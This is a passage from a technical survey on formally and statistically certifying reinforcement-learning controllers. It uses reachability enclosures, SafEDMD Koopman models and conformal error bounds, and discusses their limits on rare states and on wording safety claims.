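The ReLU version of the running example has one kink between x = 0.5 and x = 1, in the term −3 max(0, x − 2/3). On this interval max(0, x − 2/3) is at least x − 2/3 and at most (2/3)(x − 0.5), the straight line through its two end values. Putting these into the policy gives

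1 ≤ u ≤ 2 − x

The environment is dx/dt = −x + u and u is at least 1, so dx/dt is at least 1 − x. The state therefore rises towards the goal from every start in the interval. This lower bound on u describes the policy poorly, since the action reaches 1.33 at the kink, but it is enough for this claim.

*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) encloses the environment's equations in the same way and carries the bounds through several time steps at once. If the result is inconclusive, the paper's program, CLIPPER, splits a range of states or a neuron's input range in two and tries each half separately. The paper compares CLIPPER with five other tools on a standard set of neural-network controllers, which had to reach a goal and avoid unsafe states. The table shows how many seconds certification took on the eight tasks where the controllers meet that requirement.

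| Task | State variables | Steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 | 10.0 |
| Sliding mass with a rotating weight | 4 | 20 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 | 2.4 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79.1 | 13.3 |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865.1 | 265.1 |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 105.5 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | failed | failed |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | failed | failed |

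Even a system with few state variables can be hard to certify. No tool certified the docking controller, which has four. One reason is that the enclosures can grow even when the real set of states does not. CLIPPER reports each set as a box with sides along the axes. If the dynamics rotate a square by 45 degrees, the smallest such box around it is √2 times as wide. Ten such rotations, each starting from the previous box, make the box 32 times as wide. Akinwande and colleagues suggest that this is why another tool, CORA, was faster on the unicycle and navigation tasks. They also replaced continuous motion with Euler steps, so these certificates do not cover what happens between steps.

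### Certifying reinforcement-learning policies

Designers can make policies easier to certify by planning for it. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) uses controllers that divide the state space into cells and apply one fixed action in each. Within a cell, a constant describes the policy exactly, so only the environment adds error. The paper's enclosures also cover the motion between control steps.

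They call a controller certified safe if the enclosure of the states it can reach, from a given set of starting states up to a given time horizon, contains no unsafe state. If the enclosure at one step lies inside the enclosure at the previous step, the certificate extends to all future time. When certification fails, their program, ReachECO, changes the action in selected cells until certification succeeds or the search runs out of options.

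On a cruise-control task, the program verified and repaired five controllers for an unlimited horizon. This took about 19 seconds per controller when Kresse and colleagues specified only which states count as a collision, and about 2 seconds when they also supplied the states from which a collision is unavoidable. The program also certified three controllers for spacecraft docking, the task on which all six tools in the table failed. The comparison is only suggestive, because those tools were tested on different controllers and the program had modified the ones it certified. All the tasks had few state variables.

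The clearest comparison with ordinary testing comes from a simulated car, whose controller showed no unsafe behaviour in 1,000 runs even though the enclosure reached an unsafe state after three steps. Changing 39 cells, which took 42 seconds, was enough to certify it. Sampled runs almost never visited several of these cells. Kresse and colleagues leave open whether the original controller had a rare fault or the enclosure was too loose, so a failed certificate is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove danger.

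Some guarantees cover a policy's actions but not their consequences. In *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation*, He, Huang and colleagues (2026) bounded the actions a trained policy could take if its observations were slightly wrong. They then measured the share of states in which all these actions kept a safety margin. Their method had the highest share, 99.1%, and the fewest collisions, 1.7%. An ordinary TD3 agent had the second-highest share, 98.4%, but collided in 15% of runs, while an agent trained with a limit on average cost had a share of 97.4% and collided in only 4%. A policy can therefore act safely in most individual states and still collide often, so supporting a claim about collisions requires analyzing the closed loop of policy and environment.

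### SafEDMD

SafEDMD applies the same idea to a Koopman model learned from data. Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues (2024), in *SafEDMD*, proceed in four steps:

1. Hold the input at zero and record pairs of successive states, then do the same with each input switched on alone.
2. Fit a matrix to each set of pairs and combine them into a bilinear model.
3. Bound the model's error r in every state and for every input in the sampled range.
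4. Search for a controller, and a region around the goal, for which the loop is stable under every error within the bound.

With Ψ(x) as the dictionary's values in state x, the bound is

‖r(x, u)‖ ≤ c_x‖Ψ(x)‖ + c_u‖u‖

The method places the goal at x = 0 and uses dictionary functions that are zero there, except for a constant that it handles separately. The permitted error is then zero at the goal, which is essential for claiming that the agent reaches it. If we knew only that |w| ≤ 0.1 near the goal in the running example, the model de/dt = −2e + w could settle anywhere within 0.05 of the goal, so we could claim only that the agent gets that close.

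Let e and v be the deviations of the state and the action from their values at the goal, so that v = u − 1. The environment is e⁺ = 0.9e + 0.1v. With the linear policy v = −e, the model gives a next state of 0.8e, with an error of at most (c_x + c_u)|e|. The loop is therefore guaranteed to be stable if c_x + c_u is below 0.2.

In their pendulum example, Strässer and colleagues used 6,000 samples and a dictionary of the angle, its rate of change and the sine of the angle. They set both constants to 0.0003, and fitting the model and designing the controller took less than a second. A controller designed from a linear model fitted to the same data, without an error bound, failed to stabilise the pendulum. *Koopman-based control of nonlinear systems with closed-loop guarantees* (2024) extends the method from stability to performance, such as a limit on how much the loop amplifies disturbances.

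The main gap is in the constants. The theorem bounds the estimation error for independent samples and shows that the constants in this bound shrink with more data and shorter time steps. It assumes that a bound of the same form exists for the projection error. In their later overview, Strässer and colleagues write that a rigorous bound on the projection error is missing and that the constants can be hard to compute for unknown systems. They also note that simulations meet the bound with far less data than the theory requires. Computation is another limit because the work of designing the controller grows with the sixth power of the dictionary's size. At that rate, the 495 polynomials for LunarLander would take about 20 trillion times as much work as the pendulum's three functions.

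SafEDMD also designs its own controller. To certify an existing agent, the builder would have to put the trained policy into the bilinear model and bound the network's output. With a simulator, the builder can draw independent samples, check that the input enters the equations linearly, and confirm that the policy keeps the system at rest at the goal, which training does not guarantee. The assumed bound on projection error usually remains unchecked.

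### Conformal bounds on the surrogate's error

Conformal prediction estimates an error bound from test runs, without equations for the agent or the environment. For each of n calibration runs, which must not be the ones used to fit the surrogate, the tester records the surrogate's largest one-step error. The tester then sorts these n numbers and takes the one in position

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 runs and α = 0.05, this is the 950th smallest. If a new run comes from the same distribution as the calibration runs, its largest error stays within this bound with a probability of at least 95%.

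*PCA-DDReach* (2025) describes how to compute a surrogate's reachable set and enlarge it by such a bound. *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments* (2026) uses conformal bounds on the error of a learned environment model while training the policy with reinforcement learning.

The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky set can give a bound that fails more than 5% of the time. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) uses a stricter guarantee that holds for the actual calibration set with a stated confidence. Even then, *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that a set that contains a future run with the stated probability may not be close to the full set of reachable states.

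The larger problem is that the error bound depends on the test distribution. In the running example, suppose the surrogate is x⁺ = 1 + 0.8(x − 1) and all calibration runs start between 0.8 and 1.2. The surrogate's one-step error never exceeds 0.013 in these runs. An agent resting at −1 stays there, but the surrogate predicts that it moves to −0.6. This error of 0.4 is about 30 times the bound.

A change of policy can have the same effect. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model is dx/dt = u, the real system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, and negative x is unsafe. The calibration policy always uses a negative u, so x rises and every run is safe. The builder then designs a new controller that should stay safe for any model error up to the conformal bound r. Near x = 0, this controller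 must use u of at least r, because the model predicts that a positive u raises x. In the real system, a positive u lowers x, and the state becomes unsafe. At x = 0 the model's error is at least 2r, twice the bound, because the new controller takes actions that no calibration run included.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues deal with this by enlarging the bound to cover the shift and updating the policy in small steps, with new calibration runs at each step. This circularity does not arise if someone only wants to explain a finished agent, because the policy is fixed. It returns if they retrain the agent or use the surrogate to override its actions. A tester can make sure that the calibration runs are independent, but usually cannot verify that future use will resemble them.

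### Behaviour in rare states

Suppose an agent does something dangerous in one state out of 10,000, and the surrogate misses it completely. The chance that 1,000 independent samples contain no such state is

0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

so the test misses the behaviour 90% of the time. A 95% chance of finding it at least once takes about 30,000 samples. If the surrogate's error is 1 in these states and 0 elsewhere, its mean squared error is only 0.0001, a hundredth of the threshold that Redman used for the fitted models.

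A dangerous state that is rare at each step can still appear in many runs. If the states in a run were independent, about 10% of runs with 1,000 steps would include the dangerous state. A conformal bound on the largest error per run, with α = 0.05, would then probably detect the problem, because more than 5% of calibration runs would have an error of 1. With runs of 100 steps, only about 1% would include the state, and the same bound would normally miss it. A conformal bound that fails in at most one run in 10,000 needs at least 9,999 calibration runs, because with fewer the formula gives no finite bound.

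Tests that find no failures have the same limit. The 1,000 safe runs of the simulated car are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 0.3%. An enclosure of all reachable states includes each state however rarely the agent visits it, which is the enclosure's main advantage for rare behaviour.

### Wording the claim

A usable safety claim includes the region, the time horizon, the error bound and the feature claimed. "The linear model shows that the agent is stable" lacks the detail a reader needs to check it. The two claims below include all four items for the running example. The second is about the example's stepped version, with the surrogate x⁺ = 1 + 0.8(x − 1).

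| | Proved bound | Conformal bound |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Every start from 0.44 to 1.56, with no outside push | Starts drawn from 0.8 to 1.2 in the same way as the 999 calibration runs |
| Horizon | Unlimited | 200 steps, as in the calibration runs |
| Error bound | At most (3\|e\| + \|e\|²)\|e\|, from the equations | At most 0.013 per step, with a probability of at least 95% |
| Feature | The agent reaches the goal | The agent stays within 0.2 of the goal, with the same probability |

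The second claim follows because an agent within 0.2 of the goal is at most 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.013 = 0.173 away one step later. Neither claim covers a start at −0.5, from which the agent goes to the unsafe outcome.

The claim should also identify the exact version of the policy and say whether the error bound is proved, estimated from samples or assumed. For a SafEDMD model with an unverified projection error, an accurate claim would begin "If the model's error is at most c_x‖Ψ(x)‖ + c_u‖u‖ throughout this region, then …".
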